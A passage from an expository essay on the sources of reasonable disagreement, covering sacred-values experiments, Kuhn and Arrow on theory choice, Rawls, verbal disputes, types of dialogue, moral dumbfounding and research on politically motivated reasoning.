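| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
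| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

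In other versions the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity.

Participants who were not absolutists opposed the deal less when it came with a benefit, as the weighting model predicts, but the absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on the absolutists. Among the students, the odds of intense anger and disgust roughly halved, as did the odds that refugees would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among the settlers, intense support for violence fell to about a quarter of its level. Yet the concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would work.

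These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that sacred values are just very heavy weights, because on that view adding money to a deal should never make it worse. The weighting model could fit the results if we added a third value, such as honour, and supposed that taking money reduces a person's honour. But if we can add a new value whenever people do something surprising, the model no longer predicts much. Ginges and colleagues also don't claim that sacred values are infinitely valuable. Their participants seemed willing to consider giving up something sacred if the other side did the same.

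The deals were hypothetical, though, and the study measured what people said. Someone who opposes a deal may exaggerate their outrage to discourage it. Ginges and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. The backfire results are strong enough to hold under a stricter test, but the effect of symbolic concessions on settlers' support for violence is weaker, with a *p*-value of 0.06 even on a one-tailed test.

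Atran later reported similar results from work with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, in a summary reposted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012). Material offers backfired in disputes over religious matters such as Shariah law and over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. These studies come from the same group of researchers, so they do not independently confirm each other.

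In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod also describe interviewing leaders involved in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict to compare them with the public. Ginges and colleagues quote two of these interviews from 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, said that if Israel apologised for 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Each wanted something the other side could give without losing land or money, but neither side had offered it.

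### Scientists who share the same criteria

Even scientists can agree about what makes a theory good and still choose different theories. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn lists five standard criteria. A theory should be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in leading to new discoveries. He argues that these criteria are imprecise and often conflict.

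In the eighteenth century, for example, chemists disagreed about whether burning things take up oxygen or release a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory explained the weights of substances before and after a reaction, while the phlogiston theory explained why metals are much more alike than the ores they come from. Each theory was more accurate about one of these facts, and chemists could disagree about which fact mattered more without violating any of the criteria.

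Astronomers choosing between Ptolemy and Copernicus had a harder problem. Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It also conflicted with the accepted physics, which used a stationary Earth to explain why stones fall. It was simpler in one way, since it needed one circle per planet instead of two to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, but it didn't save astronomers any work in calculating a planet's position.

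Boyer-Kassem (2026) gives a worked example of this in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*. An astronomer might grade Ptolemy's theory as good on accuracy, good on consistency and fair on simplicity, and Copernicus's as good, bad and very good on the same values. Boyer-Kassem compares theories by their middle grade. Here both middle grades are "good", and his tie-breaking rule favours Ptolemy's theory because its other grades are closer together. If the astronomer gives simplicity twice as much weight, Copernicus's theory wins.

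Kuhn concluded that there is no single correct procedure for choosing theories. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that Kuhn thought there were many acceptable procedures, and asks whether there might be none. He treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories and applies a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

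- It works whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

The woman who never trades equality avoids the theorem by giving up the last condition, since her overall ranking always follows equality. The tax calculation avoids it by using scores, which contain more information than rankings. The philosopher Michael Morreau objected that the first condition doesn't hold in science. For instance, general relativity has a broader scope than Newton's theory, so no ranking by scope could put Newton's theory first. Okasha accepted the criticism, but it doesn't undermine Kuhn's original claim that there are too many acceptable procedures.

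Kuhn thought it useful for scientists to disagree for a while, because it spreads the risk of backing a theory that later fails. His critics ask how scientists who weigh criteria differently ever come to agree. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* suggests that they agree when one theory is better than its rivals on every criterion, as Newton's physics was better than Descartes's. The weights then make no difference, just as they make none when one policy scores highest on both equality and enterprise. Copernicus's theory was not better on every criterion at first, which may be one reason why astronomers took so long to accept it.

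Scientists may also differ less than Kuhn supposed. Schindler (2022), in *Theoretical Virtues*, surveyed natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers and found that the three groups rank the criteria very similarly. But people who rank criteria similarly can still weigh them differently, as did the two people who both put equality first and disagreed about taxes.

In the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011), the philosopher John Norton makes a more basic objection. He argues that by calling the criteria "values", Kuhn suggests that scientists are free to choose them, as a community may choose to forbid killing even in war. But scientists have good reason to want consistent theories, because an inconsistent theory can't be true. Norton admits that simplicity is harder to defend in this way, since the world may not be simple. He adds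 that everything Kuhn says about values would apply equally well to a cult with elaborate doctrines.

Norton's objection suggests an important difference between science and politics. Two scientists who weigh simplicity differently can in principle find out whose weighting leads to better predictions, but two voters who weigh equality differently have no obvious equivalent test.

### Living with reasonable disagreement

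The political philosopher John Rawls asked how people who will never agree about such questions can live together fairly. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) calls the causes of disagreement between reasonable people the "burdens of judgment". People have to balance different kinds of evidence and values, and they can do this differently without being foolish or selfish. Their concepts are often vague, and their life experience affects how they weigh evidence and values. Rawls therefore expects free people to go on holding different religious and philosophical views. According to *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, he reasons that a government could unite everyone behind one such view only by oppression.

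Rawls's solution is an "overlapping consensus", in which citizens keep their different views of life but all support the same basic political principles, each for their own reasons. One person might support freedom of worship because she thinks God wants sincere faith, and another because he thinks people should run their own lives. Rawls doesn't expect this to produce agreement on every policy, and says a reasonable constitution must allow for decisions by voting.

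Critics such as the philosopher Michael Sandel reply that people disagree about justice for the same reasons they disagree about religion. If the burdens of judgment make it unfair to impose one religion on everyone, it is not clear why the state may impose one view of justice. Rawls partly allows for this by accepting several conceptions of justice as reasonable, but all of them are liberal.

He also builds some of the agreement into his definitions. He defines reasonable people as those who offer others fair terms of cooperation and accept what follows from the burdens of judgment. He calls doctrines that reject democracy "politically unreasonable" and writes that political liberalism requires no further discussion of them. These definitions may be a sensible way to decide whose objections a constitution must satisfy, but they give the people they exclude no reason to change their minds.

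Rawls's answer is more useful for people who do accept the constitution. Two voters who weigh equality and enterprise differently can accept an election result as fair even though neither has persuaded the other about taxes.

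## The view that the parties differ over words or over the purpose of the discussion

So far, both sides of the tax debate have used words in the same way and have had the same goal, to decide what the government should do. People in real arguments can't assume either. If they mean different things by "fair", or want different things from the discussion, they may never find out whether they disagree about taxes.

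### Disputes that disappear with a word

A well-known example of a verbal dispute comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel clings to the trunk and keeps moving, so that the trunk always stays between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on what "go round" means, and people who see this have nothing left to argue about. The man does go round the squirrel if the phrase means passing to the north of it, then to the east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time.

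Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute as verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. It is often hard to say what a word means, so he offers a test that doesn't require definitions:

1. Bar the parties from using the disputed word.
2. Ask them to state, in other words, something they still disagree about that is part of the original dispute.
3. If they can, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that instead. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

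Suppose two people disagree about whether Pluto is a planet. Without the word "planet", they can still discuss Pluto's size, shape and orbit and the other icy bodies nearby, and they may agree about all of these. They might still disagree about how to use the word, if one wants astronomers to use terms in whatever way is most useful to science and the other prefers to respect tradition. Chalmers doesn't count disagreements about the word, so on his account no dispute remains.

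Chalmers contrasts it with a dispute about whether O. J. Simpson, whom a jury acquitted in 1995, was a murderer. Without using the word "murderer", people can still disagree about whether he killed his ex-wife with a knife. If they agreed about that, they would probably agree about the original question too, so their dispute is not merely about the word.

A dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and real between another. Philosophers disagree about whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. When they stop using the phrase "free will", some still disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible for what they do. Others agree about how responsible people are and differ only over whether that is enough to call them free.

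The test can also fail for a different reason in disputes about values. Suppose one person calls a tax fair and another calls it unfair. Without the word "fair", they may find that one was thinking of what people can afford to pay and the other of charging everyone the same rate. They can easily agree which taxes fit each description, but they will probably still disagree about which kind the government should impose. If we then bar "should", "ought", "right" and "better" as well, they will soon have no words left to state their disagreement, even though they still disagree.

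Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion and accepts that a dispute that fails the test this way may still be real. He thinks such exceptions are rare because they arise only for words that express especially basic concepts. But people often state their moral starting points in these words, so the exceptions are probably more common in moral disputes than elsewhere.

Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a philosophical dispute is merely verbal, the right response would be to declare it over. Mistaking a substantive dispute for a verbal one therefore gives people an excuse to dismiss a real objection as a quibble.

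### Words worth fighting over

Even when a dispute is about a word, the word may matter. Chalmers's examples are "marriage" and "murder" in law, and "torture" and "terrorism" in politics, where a community's decision to apply the word can greatly change how people feel about an act. Two other accounts start from cases like these and deny that people who argue about a word must be confused.

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a sport like skittles in which nobody keeps score. The champions are the team that plays best, but there are no judges to decide which team that is. One team specialises in speed, another in accuracy, and others in height, swerve or spin. Every bowler needs a little of each, so the supporters all judge the same skills, but they rank them differently. Each group of supporters calls its own team the true champions and tries to win over the others,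 and no general rule could settle which group is right.

Gallie thinks that "art", "democracy", "social justice" and "a Christian life" work in much the same way. People use each term to praise an achievement with several parts, and they can rank those parts differently by importance. Nobody can predict how new circumstances will change what counts as success. Each side also knows that others dispute its use of the term, and partly understands why.

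Democracy, for example, may mean above all that a majority can remove the government, that any citizen can rise to political leadership, or that citizens take a continuous part in politics. Gallie finds only two main conceptions of social justice. Under one, people should get what they have earned, and under the other, everyone who cooperates should get what they need for a worthwhile life. People who argue about fair taxes often seem to be split between these two conceptions.

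Gallie anticipates the objection that the teams are playing different games and should stop competing. He replies that they may all be trying to live up to the same original model, such as an admired team of the past, and that competition may help them do so better than any would alone. For democracy, the model is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, including the French Revolution.

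A common origin doesn't seem to be enough to make a dispute about more than words, though. American football and soccer both descend from games played at English schools, but if a fan of one told a fan of the other that the other game wasn't real football, they wouldn't be disagreeing about much. Gallie also has to claim that the competition improves what everyone is trying to achieve, and he admits that for democracy it may only "fan the flames of conflict".

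Chalmers's test makes the disagreement clearer by removing the word "democracy". People could then agree about which countries let voters remove the government and which have many active citizens, but they would probably still disagree about which of these matters more. That is a disagreement about how to weigh values, like the one between equality and enterprise, except that the side that wins also gets to apply an admired word to what it values.

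Philosophers have often reasoned that if two people really disagree about whether something is good, they must mean the same thing by "good". In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) reject this inference, because people who mean different things by a word may be disagreeing about how they ought to use it.

In an example from Plunkett and Sundell, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili for a party. After tasting it, Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, but there is no settled standard for how hot a chili must be to count as spicy. Each uses the word with a different threshold, so both may be saying something literally true. But each is also urging the other to adopt their threshold. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. The choice of threshold matters because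 cooks who agree that a dish is spicy usually stop adding spice.

Two sports fans may know every race the racehorse Secretariat won and still disagree about whether he was an athlete. If a newspaper is choosing the century's greatest athletes, the answer determines whether a horse can be on the list.

This can be reconciled with Chalmers's view. If Oscar and Callie couldn't use the word "spicy", they could still disagree about whether to add more chili powder. Once they agreed about that, they would have little reason to keep arguing about the word.

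Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. They do seem unnecessary. Suppose a pacifist and a soldier disagree about whether killing in war is wrong. If the pacifist accepted the soldier's use of "wrong" and used another word himself, he would still want the killing to stop. Plunkett and Sundell could accept this, since they present their account as a strong candidate for explaining disputes about values and don't insist that it explains any particular kind. But the example suggests that in the most serious moral disputes, the word is a small part of what people care about.

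### What people take science to be

Oscar and Callie can see at once that they are applying "spicy" differently. People may be slower to notice this with a word like "science", because they seldom ask each other what it means. In *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask*, Dubova and Liu (2026) asked 92 scientists and 99 members of the US public to rate 18 descriptions of science, most of them metaphors, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows the percentage of each group that agreed with each of a selection of these descriptions.

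| Description of science | Public | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven exploration | 99 | 96 |
| A search for truth | 96 | 83 |
| A mirror of reality | 72 | 42 |
| Making simplified representations of the world | 67 | 87 |
| A free marketplace of competing ideas | 58 | 40 |
| Constructing reality instead of discovering it | 19 | 42 |

To measure agreement within each group, Dubova and Liu calculated the correlation between the ratings of every pair of people. A correlation of 1 would mean that two people's ratings rose and fell together perfectly from one description to the next, and 0 would mean that their ratings were unrelated. The scientists agreed with each other less than the public did, with an average correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.37, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.002).

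A scientist's field, age and gender did not help predict their answers. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *What is science?*, Dubova suspects that scientists develop their own approaches through experience, much as chefs do.

Neither the scientists nor the public sample was representative. About nine in ten of the scientists were visitors to the Santa Fe Institute, which favours creative work across disciplines, and the public sample came from an online survey platform. The descriptions were also ambiguous. Some participants judged what science is like, and others judged what it should be like. Among those who agreed that science is a game, one meant that it was fun, and another meant that it involved strategy in choosing topics and journals.

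In *Everyone knows what science is… until you ask*, a post named after the study, the education blogger Pedro (2026) suggests that scientists may just be quicker to notice the limits of a metaphor, and may disagree less about science than about how to describe it. The measure can't rule this out. If scientists have reservations about nearly every description, their ratings will be closer together, so small differences in how they read the questions will lower the correlations more.

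Dubova and Liu speculate that some disputes about method, such as how often scientists should repeat each other's experiments, come from different ideas of what science is. Someone who thinks of science as building with bricks may be keener to check each one. But Dubova and Liu didn't observe any such disputes in their survey. And two scientists who stopped using the word "science" could still disagree about whether to spend a grant on repeating an old experiment.

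### Different model cases

Some words may be harder to set aside because people use them to decide what counts as a good reason. Wee (2025), in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, argues that deep disagreements involve such concepts, including evidence and fairness. People understand these concepts through model cases, and people with very different model cases may reason differently while using the same word. Wee thinks this goes further than a clash of hinge commitments. On Pritchard's account, such a clash gives people different starting points but leaves them reasoning in much the same way.

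His first example is a dispute about whether vaccines cause autism. A scientist's model case of evidence is a comparison between large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children, while a sceptic's is a child who first shows signs of autism shortly after a vaccination. When the scientist points out that autism is equally common in both groups, the sceptic replies that the statistics must have missed something, and asks what would count as evidence if a case like that child's doesn't.

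Two doctors may disagree about how much weight individual cases deserve compared with large trials, but both accept that trials are evidence. The sceptic, by contrast, does not accept statistics as evidence about vaccines at all, and Wee expects her to do something similar in related disputes.

He makes the same distinction in the debate over quotas. A politician who supports quotas only until opportunities are equal shares an ideal with an opponent who wants equal opportunity now, but a politician who says that equal opportunity is always a tool of the powerful doesn't share that ideal.

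The vaccine dispute is not verbal, because the two would still disagree about whether vaccines cause autism if they couldn't use the word "evidence". Large studies show that vaccines don't cause autism. Wee claims that the sceptic can't recognise this, because nobody can assess a concept of evidence without already relying on one. He thinks people can still rationally adopt new model cases, but not in the usual way, by offering each other evidence.

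This may be too pessimistic about the ordinary route. The sceptic believes timing matters, so the scientist can start there. Signs of autism often appear at about the age when children have some of their vaccinations, so some children will show them soon after a jab whatever the cause, and unvaccinated children will show them at the same age. The sceptic can follow this argument without changing her idea of evidence. If she still isn't persuaded, it may be because she doesn't trust the people who collected the figures. Wee allows that such a sceptic may accept standard scientific evidence about other technologies, which suggests she understands the scientist's concept of evidence well enough.

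### Six kinds of dialogue

Two people who agree on what their words mean may still be talking for different purposes. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguish six main types of dialogue by the situation each starts from and the goal the parties share.

| Type | How it begins | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The parties hold conflicting views | To resolve the conflict by argument |
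| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | To establish it |
| Negotiation | The parties' interests conflict | To make a deal |
| Deliberation | The parties need to act | To decide what to do |
| Information seeking | One party knows something the other doesn't | To pass it on |
| Quarrel | The parties are angry with each other | To air their grievances and reach some accommodation |

A move that is proper in one type of conversation can be improper in another. A union can threaten to strike as part of a negotiation, but a scientist who threatened to strike unless her colleagues accepted her theory would be giving them no reason to believe it. Conversations often change type without harm, as when two people deciding whether to raise a tax stop to look up how much it brought in last year. Problems arise when only one of them notices the change, or when they were having different kinds of conversation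 from the start.

Suppose Ruth and Owen sit on a town council that is considering a higher property tax. Ruth wants to find out how much it would raise. She tells Owen that her best estimate is £4 million, but that it could be as low as £3 million because she doesn't know how many landlords would sell. Owen thinks they are bargaining over the budget. "Call it three and a half," he says, "and I'll back your library." Ruth is annoyed, since agreeing on a figure won't make the tax raise that amount. She asks for his party's estimates, but he refuses to share them because they would reveal how large a rise his party could accept.

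Owen has behaved badly if the discussion is an inquiry, because he has offered a favour in place of evidence and withheld relevant figures. Both moves are normal in a negotiation, but there it is odd for Ruth to volunteer the weakest point in her case and then ask her opponent to reveal what he knows. Each now has some reason to suspect the other of bad faith, although neither has reasoned badly and they may have much the same opinion of the tax.

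Aumann's theorem does not help them while this goes on, because a negotiator has good reason to keep his real opinion from becoming common knowledge. Ruth could help by asking whether they are estimating revenue or agreeing on a budget. They could then estimate the revenue before agreeing on the budget.

### Agreeing on where to start

Ruth's question belongs to what Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, of the University of Amsterdam, call the opening stage of a discussion. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, describes how people would argue if they wanted only to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. In the confrontation stage, they find out that they disagree. In the opening stage, they decide to try to resolve it and agree on who will defend which view, what rules to follow and which propositions they both accept as starting points. They exchange arguments only after that, and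 in the concluding stage they decide whether either side has succeeded.

Several of the theory's ten rules protect this arrangement. Nobody may present a premise as agreed when it isn't, or deny one that both sides have accepted. The parties must also avoid confusingly ambiguous wording and interpret each other carefully, which should prevent many verbal disputes.

If one party wants to use a premise that the other doesn't accept, van Eemeren and Grootendorst advise them to discuss that premise separately first. Someone who wants to argue for a tax on the grounds that equality takes priority would first have to defend that priority. But the separate discussion needs agreed starting points of its own, and the parties may not find any. In that case they can't resolve their difference by argument, and trying to is pointless. They can still settle it, for instance by taking a vote or asking a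 third person to decide, but van Eemeren and Grootendorst distinguish settling a difference from resolving it.

This comes close to Fogelin's view that argument needs common ground, but here the parties discover whether they have any by trying to list it, so nobody has to decide in advance that their disagreement is deep. In practice, people rarely hold an opening stage. They tend to find out what they don't share halfway through the argument, when one of them doesn't believe a premise that seemed obvious to the other. Someone in Owen's position may also prefer not to list his starting points, since doing so would put him at a disadvantage.

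### How to tell whether purpose is the problem

A test like Chalmers's can show whether a dispute is about purpose. The parties agree on a purpose, rather than barring a word, and see whether any disagreement remains. Ruth and Owen could agree to discuss only revenue for ten minutes, promise that nothing they say will bind their votes, and each write down an honest estimate. If both write £4 million, they had no disagreement about revenue. If Ruth writes £4 million and Owen writes £2 million, they have a substantive disagreement about revenue that their confusion over purpose had hidden.

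When people won't cooperate with such a test, it helps to ask what would make them stop arguing. Someone who would drop the matter in exchange for an apology, or for support on another vote, is probably not mainly trying to find out whether a claim is true. Another clue is that both sides complain more about how the other is behaving than about what the other believes, for example that the other refuses to commit to anything or treats every admission as a surrender.

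These signs can mislead. A person may want an apology and also be right about the facts, and people don't always know or admit what they want from an argument. Agreeing on the purpose of a discussion can also change people's opinions, perhaps because they stop suspecting each other and become friendlier. Chalmers notes that people who settle what a word means may likewise agree only because they have become more cooperative. Ruth and Owen can reduce this risk by writing down their estimates before they discuss them.

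Sometimes the parties understand each other's purposes but disagree about which purpose is right. Owen may believe that councils ought to set taxes by bargaining, because that gives every party a share in the result, while Ruth believes that they ought to follow the evidence. Mathematicians can disagree in a similar way about what mathematics is for. In such cases, asking about the purpose reveals a disagreement about values, which the parties still have to deal with.

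## The view that loyalty and intuition come before the stated premises

Many psychologists think that people often reach a conclusion first, from a gut feeling or because their side believes it, and then look for premises to support it. On this view, refuting one of those premises changes little, because the conclusion never depended on it and the person can find another. The accounts so far mostly assume instead that people hold their conclusions because of the premises they give.

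### Judging first and reasoning afterwards

Haidt (2001) begins *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* with a story about Julie and Mark, an adult sister and brother on holiday together. They have sex once, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it, keep it secret, feel closer afterwards and decide not to do it again. Most people who hear the story say at once that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, and then remember the contraception. They say the two will suffer emotionally, which contradicts the story. Many eventually admit that they can't give a reason but insist that they "just know it's wrong".

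Haidt concludes that moral judgments usually come from intuitions. A moral intuition is a feeling that something is good or bad which appears suddenly, without the person being aware of any steps that led to it. His model has four main parts:

1. An intuition produces a judgment.
2. The person then searches for reasons that support the judgment.
3. They give these reasons to other people. When this persuades anyone, it does so by triggering a new intuition in the listener.
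4. The judgments of friends and allies also influence people directly, even when nobody gives a reason.

Haidt allows that people occasionally reason their way to a judgment, mainly when their first intuition is weak, and he thinks philosophers may do this more than most. He also allows that people occasionally imagine themselves in someone else's place and feel a new intuition that competes with the first.

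The model predicts that two people's views will move closer together if at least one of them starts without a strong intuition. If both start with strong and opposite intuitions, as in many arguments about abortion, the reasons they give will have little effect and may even push their views further apart.

It also suggests a different reading of Fogelin's abortion example. Research from 1991 found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and the researchers took the belief to explain the opposition. Haidt replies that the opposition could just as well explain the belief. If so, when two people argue about when life begins, neither one's view on abortion depends on the answer. The correlation fits both explanations, and Haidt offers his model only as a plausible alternative.

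### Whether people really lack reasons

The story of Julie and Mark comes from an unpublished 2000 study in which Haidt and two colleagues interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the interviewers also told them a story about cannibalism, offered them juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach, and asked them to sign away their souls. At first 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and this rose to only 32% after an interviewer had challenged their reasons. Haidt and his colleagues used the term "moral dumbfounding" for cases where people stubbornly kept a judgment but were puzzled to find that they had no reasons for it.

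In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue that the students did have reasons, but the interviewers had ruled them out. The researchers first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that nobody would suffer any bad consequences. A reader who doesn't believe the act was harmless has an ordinary reason to condemn it. So does a reader who thinks it was reckless, since people condemn drunk drivers even when they get home safely.

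Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of what the siblings did. The interviewer argued that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody who heard this changed their verdict, and 15 of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

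In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who had no reason to disapprove because they believed that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Of 53 students, 14 met both conditions, and only four of these disapproved. In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one said he had only been reporting what most people think, which left one student dumbfounded.

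McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that agreeing with a reason does not show that it produced the judgment. Suppose Pat decides not to go for a swim because it is too much effort. His friend adds that the beach will be crowded anyway, and Pat says, "Exactly!" He agrees with this reason, but it isn't why he decided not to go.

McHugh and colleagues gave the story to 110 people, and 20 of them chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". When they excluded everyone who agreed with a reason about harm or norms, as Royzman and colleagues had done, 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. When they excluded only people who had both agreed with such a reason and mentioned one in their own words, 52 remained and eight were dumbfounded. Of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong in the siblings' behaviour, 12 had agreed with a reason for condemning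 it, so agreeing with a reason is a poor guide to the basis of someone's judgment. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, have since found dumbfounding in samples from China, India and the Middle East.

The stricter test has the opposite fault, because people don't always write down every reason they have. Dumbfounding probably happens, but much less often than the first study suggested.

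In Haidt's model, people search for reasons after judging, and most people who search will find some, so the rarity of moral dumbfounding doesn't refute it. Royzman and colleagues allow that some students may have expected harm because they already thought the act was wrong. To test the model properly, researchers need to know whether the judgment or the reasons came first, and they can't learn that from a list of the reasons people accept.

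### Loyalty and numerical skill

Gut feeling or group loyalty can lead people to a conclusion before they have premises for it. Darmstadter points out in *The Limits of Argument* that people take most of their general beliefs from sources they trust, since nobody can check everything. Some of these beliefs tie a person to a party or a church, so giving them up may mean losing friends.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, call the resulting bias identity-protective cognition. They argue that it makes sense for each individual. One voter's mistake about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but a voter who disagrees with everyone they know could lose friends and even work. Most factual beliefs never become signs of group loyalty. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for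 example.

A rival explanation is that people disagree about such facts because they don't understand the science. If so, people who are better at interpreting data should disagree less. Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2013 on 1,111 American adults, whose numeracy they measured with a set of word problems. Some participants saw these results from an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
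|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream were more likely to get worse than people who didn't. About 75% of the users got better, compared with 84% of the others. The cream seems to work at first glance because far more of its users got better than got worse, and more people got better with it than without it. But many more people used the cream than didn't, so the two groups have to be compared by proportion.

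Other participants saw the same figures presented as results from a study of cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. These figures showed whether crime went down or up, instead of whether rashes got better or worse. For each topic, half the versions swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer.

When the figures were about the skin cream, more numerate people did substantially better. When they were about the gun ban, people's answers depended on their politics. Liberals did better when the figures showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better when the figures showed that it increased crime. Among less numerate people, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to give it than those whose politics didn't. Among highly numerate people, the gap was about 45 points. Kahan and colleagues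 concluded that people use their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suits their side.

Later studies support only part of this. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, again found that politics affected how people read the figures, but they did not find that the effect grew with numeracy. In an email reproduced in *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Kahan objected that their sample differed from his in size and in its spread of numeracy and political views. His objection is fair, since a small study can easily miss a difference between subgroups. But in 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the US population. So there is good evidence that politics affects how people read data,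 but much weaker evidence that numerical skill increases the effect.

### Loyalty or a different prior

Even the better-supported finding has two possible explanations. Someone who doubts an unwelcome study may be protecting their standing in a group, or they may have had good reason to expect a different result. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticized the usual experiments for not separating these explanations. Liberals and conservatives differ in their loyalties and in what they already believe about guns, so either could explain why they respond differently to a study.

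Suppose a woman is 90% sure that gun bans reduce crime and thinks four out of five studies on bans reach the right conclusion. If a new study reports that bans increase crime, she should give it about a 31% chance of being right. A man who trusts studies as much as she does, but is 90% sure that bans increase crime, should give it a 97% chance. They could disagree this much even if neither belonged to a party or cared what their friends thought.

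Kahan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking what the figures showed rather than whether gun bans work. A person's opinion about guns shouldn't change what 75 is as a proportion of 298, but it can affect how carefully they look at the figures. People adding up a restaurant bill are more likely to check the sum if the total seems far too high. Similarly, a conservative whose first glance at the table suggests that the ban worked may look again and notice the proportions, while a liberal sees what she expected and moves on. Only people with some numerical skill will find the correct answer on a second look, so this selective checking could also produce a wider gap among the highly numerate.

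One way to separate the two explanations is to measure what people believe beforehand. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand did this in three studies, published in 2021 as *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. After they adjusted for prior beliefs about the facts, political identity still affected how people reasoned, but no more strongly among people with greater reasoning ability. The effect of prior beliefs, however, did tend to grow with ability. This suggests that loyalty matters, but that skilled reasoners may disagree more because they apply their existing beliefs more thoroughly.

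This kind of adjustment depends on how well prior beliefs are measured. A few survey questions about guns won't capture every belief that affects how a person judges a gun study, such as how far they trust the people who run such studies. The prior beliefs may also come from loyalty, if people learned them from their party.

In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), the economist Michael Thaler asked participants to guess the answers to factual questions on politically sensitive subjects, choosing numbers they thought were as likely to be too high as too low. They then saw a message saying either that the true answer was higher than their guess or that it was lower. The message came from a source that always told the truth or from one that always lied, and participants estimated how likely it was to have come from the truthful one. Since they had thought "higher" and "lower" equally likely, neither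 message should have seemed more believable than the other, whatever their prior beliefs. Yet participants trusted the message more when it favoured their party.

This is stronger evidence of bias, because a difference in priors can't easily explain it. But it depends on people's guesses being in the middle of what they thought likely. It also doesn't show that people were protecting their place in a group, since they may just have preferred to believe good news about their side. And trusting welcome messages somewhat too much is very different from having no interest in the evidence.

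### Deep conflict

If loyalty keeps some disputes going, philosophers may have misdiagnosed them. In *Deep disagreement and deep conflict*, Almagro (2024) distinguishes two kinds of deep dispute. In a deep disagreement, people differ over the standards for settling the question. In a deep conflict, they belong to rival groups, and a "deep story", a phrase Almagro borrows from the sociologist Arlie Hochschild, underlies the dispute. Each side is sure it is in the right, blames its suffering on the other and wants to punish the other for it.

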